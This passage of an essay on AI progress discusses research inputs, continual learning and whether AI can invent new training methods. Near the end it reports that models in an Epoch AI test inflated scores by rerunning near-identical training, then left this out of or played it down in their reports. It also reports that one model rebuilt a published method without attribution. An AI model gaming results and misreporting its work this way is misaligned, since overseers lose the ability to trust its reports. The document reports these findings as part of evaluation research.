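But these programs worked by searching through possible moves, and much of their improvement came from faster chips. They kept improving because one method kept getting more computing power, so their progress is poor evidence that new methods arrive on time. A graph of how well computers understood photographs or ordinary conversation would have shown much less progress.

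Chips in the 1980s and 1990s also got faster whatever happened to AI, because people were buying them for offices and homes. Today a large part of the demand for the most advanced chips comes from AI companies. If investors lost interest in AI, growth in computing power could slow along with the research, and the next AI winter might show up more clearly on a graph than earlier ones did.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

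Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so the next paradigm could be harder to find than the last. Alexander thinks this effect and the growing number of researchers roughly cancel out, leaving the time between advances about constant. He also says the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any earlier field, and that AI systems will soon add to that number.

Computer chips are the best-documented example of this balance. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated the research effort behind Moore's law by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Chips kept up with Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort this took grew 18-fold, doubling about every ten years.

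That fits Alexander's account of the past. It also means that the steady pace depended on research continuing to expand, which it can't do forever. Economists often summarise the relationship with a number called r, which Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, defines as

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

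Inputs here include researchers' work and compute for experiments. Suppose that r is 1 and that inputs triple every year, so methods also become three times as efficient every year. If the inputs then stop growing, the simplest model of this kind gives, t years later,

growth rate = g / (1 + gt/r)

where g is the earlier growth rate, about 1.1 for a yearly tripling. After one year, efficiency is growing by 69% a year instead of 200%, and after five years by 18%. Researchers keep making discoveries, but growth slows sharply without anyone reaching a ceiling.

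If AI does the research, better AI increases the inputs to research. With r above 1, each improvement then leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that this loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop sustains itself at a strength of 1, its current strength is 0.1 to 0.2. One unit of improvement then produces another 0.1 to 0.2 units, which produce a little more, for a total of 1/(1 − strength), or between 1.1 and 1.25 units. On these numbers, AI's help is much too small to replace growth in people, money and chips.

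METR estimates that AI accounts for most of a near-doubling of Anthropic's pace, which suggests a larger effect, although much of the evidence is secret. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. His estimate is an argument against runaway growth, which the S-curve view doesn't require. But he thinks that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, which counts against the idea that growth will continue on its own.

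### What might be missing

Many people expect progress to continue but think current methods lack something. Ilya Sutskever, for example, describes the field as "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job includes hundreds of such small tasks, which people learn without anyone building a separate training program for each.

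AI companies pay to train models in particular programs such as Excel. Patel argues that they would have little reason to do so if they expected models to learn on the job soon. One reply is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for web browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend more on knowledge specific to one company.

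Patel expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning during 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He compares it to the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which was already impressive in GPT-3 in 2020 and is still improving. If he is right, the next paradigm may have no clear start date, and people could argue for years about whether it has arrived.

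Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, expects fast but more ordinary progress. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he points out that much of the work of building AI has results a computer can measure, such as how many tokens a chip processes per second during training. AI agents are good at improving such numbers. Lambert thinks they could automate research on architecture and data selection for the current class of models within two to three years, but he doesn't think this will make the models very different in nature.

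He also expects the easiest efficiency gains to run out within a few years, after which developers will have to design chips and models together. So the field may not need a new paradigm for some time. Pachocki expects major advances in pretraining, an old method, as early as 2027, which could also delay the need for a new one. His forecast is more informative than an outsider's because he can see unpublished research at OpenAI, but nobody outside the company can check his reasons.

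### Ways around a fixed model

The main candidates for the next method get around the limits of a fixed model in different ways.

Continual learning lets a model keep learning while people use it, so every job provides new training material. In the simplest version, the model keeps notes and the network doesn't change. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests this with an obscure board game. A model plays ten games, and its score is how many of 21 objectives it achieves in the better of the last two. Epoch AI compares this with a run of only two games, in which the model has almost no chance to practise.

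Epoch AI found very little sign that models learned from practice when it launched the test in July 2026. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports substantial improvement from Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. This is quick progress on the ability that Patel thought was years away. However, the test uses one board game that takes a person a few hours to play, and good notes about it fall far short of the experience someone builds up over years in a job.

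A stronger version would change the network itself, but new training tends to damage old skills. *Denser ≠ Better* tested this by continually training models with a recent RL method called SDPO. The models specialised faster in the new tasks, but they still forgot old skills, and training could collapse on unfamiliar tasks.

Continual learning would probably have its own S-curve. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) analysed about 38,000 hours of AI agents working on 134 tasks and learning from the results. Average performance followed an S-curve almost exactly when plotted against the logarithm of time. Averaging over so many tasks smooths out much of the variation, but Patel expects a similar pattern. He suggests that the first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a great deal from their work, and the next thousand would learn less.

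Developers can also keep the model and widen the range of RL tasks. The small model that Zeng and colleagues trained started improving again when it was given new problems, and there seems to be room to do more of this. Lambert reports that some companies selling RL tasks have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue, although researchers consider much of what they sell bad. Better tasks wouldn't count as a new paradigm under the strict criterion, though.

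David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind, has a more radical plan. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, has raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience, without any human text. A system like this has no base model to limit it. Silver's AlphaZero learned chess this way and beat the best conventional program, but most real situations don't provide a reward as clear and simple as winning a chess game.

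Teams of agents use more inference compute without changing the model. Several copies can divide up a large job or try different approaches, but they share the same weaknesses. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance of solving the rest. Ten copies working separately will solve about a third of the set, and no number of copies will solve more than half. Epoch AI has added a team version of its board game, with up to four helpers, because single models kept repeating the same strategies.

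A commenter on Patel's essay imagines a team that goes further by noticing that it lacks some skill, building tasks to train that skill, and using them to update the model. Changing the model would get the team past the limit, and the hard part would be building the tasks without people's help.

World models start again with a different kind of pretraining. They learn, often from video, to predict what will happen in an environment instead of predicting the next word. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants them to predict a compressed description of a scene and ignore unimportant details. A robot using one of Meta's models of this type moved objects it hadn't seen before. But the head of Odyssey, a company that builds world models, told the publication Transformer that today's world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

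### How quickly could a candidate take over?

It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and Alexander thinks most of that time was spent building larger models. The next paradigm could spread faster because the computing power already exists. He also expects companies to have plenty of ideas. They won't risk much on these while language models keep improving, but he thinks that if progress stopped, they would try everything and find a replacement within months.

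Investors are already funding other approaches while progress continues. LeCun's company and World Labs, which both work on world models, have each raised about $1 billion, and so has Ineffable Intelligence. If one of these approaches is right, somebody may have a working version before the larger companies need it.

But a new method needs more than computing power. World models need first-person video of ordinary activities, and so little of it exists that start-ups are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. RL on reasoning needed base models that could already solve some problems, so it couldn't have worked much earlier even with enough chips. Some current ideas may also depend on data or models that don't exist yet.

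Companies may also have trouble recognising the right idea. Davidson explains that many new methods help little in small experiments and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design that uses only part of the network at a time makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company comparing 20 ideas in small experiments could easily reject this one, and testing them all at full size would cost as much as training 20 leading models. Alexander's estimate of a few months therefore seems optimistic to me, unless the best idea is obvious in small experiments.

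The same effect makes a new method less valuable if compute has stopped growing by the time it arrives. Davidson doubts that this matters much. In another invented example, a company's 2026 methods are about 3 times as efficient as its 2025 methods at the size of its larger 2026 model, and still 2.5 times as efficient at the size of its 2025 model.

### Can AI invent the next method?

Anthropic says Claude can now handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder. That claim doesn't cover the shifts themselves, but researchers have begun to test whether AI can come up with new methods.

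*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to match a discovery they had never seen. The discovery was SDPO, which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced in January. In SDPO, the model processes its attempt again alongside feedback, such as an error message, and recalculates the probability of each token. Training then moves the model towards these revised probabilities. This extracts far more information from each attempt than a single pass-or-fail result does, without generating new attempts.

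Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method better than a strong existing one, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Epoch AI lowered that figure to 15% after correcting for the method's slower training and excluding gains that broke the rules of the task. Even the remaining gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

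Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping good scores. If a method does nothing and scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. Both models noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly in its report, and Sol left them out.

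Newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data and still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but stopped after several bad results. These models therefore seem to have trouble carrying out research ideas as well as coming up with them.

The test was hard in some ways. Epoch AI compared the models with one successful paper, and most human teams given the same task and budget might also have failed to match it. The 3,000 GPU-hours were less than 1% of what the ScaleRL researchers used. But SDPO is an improvement to RL, a much smaller advance than a new paradigm, so a model that can't find something like it is unlikely to find the next paradigm by itself.

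Other tests from 2026 had similar results. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents a day on one chip to beat the best published methods on tasks such as classifying images and forecasting the weather. The agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 trials, and eight of those 10 were on the same task. To compare designs, the researchers divided each method into modules and counted how many differed from the closest human method. Nearly half of the agents' methods matched an existing one in every module, and 96.8% fitted within the structures people had already used. The 96.8% figure slightly overstates the lack of originality, because a new choice within a familiar module still counted as fitting.

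*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 36 longer tasks, with three attempts at each. The models usually produced working improvements, but only 3 of the 252 best solutions used a new approach. In an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect, models including Fable 5 worked without internet access and produced no fundamentally new method. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) suggests that originality alone isn't enough. GPT-5's approaches became less like human ones the longer it worked, but its unusual ideas didn't improve its results.

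Most of these experiments used small budgets and models from before September 2026. They also measured progress on a fixed score, which may encourage safe adjustments, but removing the score doesn't seem to help yet. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises two case studies from July in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, so these findings could soon be out of date.

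AI could also help the next method arrive sooner without inventing it. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, considers it possible that language models will one day discover how to learn continually, but doesn't expect it soon because they have trouble going beyond the current paradigm. The commenter on Patel's essay thinks models don't have to go beyond it, because if AI makes ordinary research much faster, people might do 5 to 15 years' work on continual learning in 1 to 3 years.

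The time saved depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose a discovery would take seven years of programming and analysis and three years of choosing ideas and waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the programming and analysis ten times as fast, the discovery takes 3.7 years instead of ten. Making them a hundred times as fast only reduces the total to about 3.1 years, because the other three years stay the same. To go much faster than that, AI would have to choose better ideas or get more out of each experiment, which are the parts of research it has done worst at so far.
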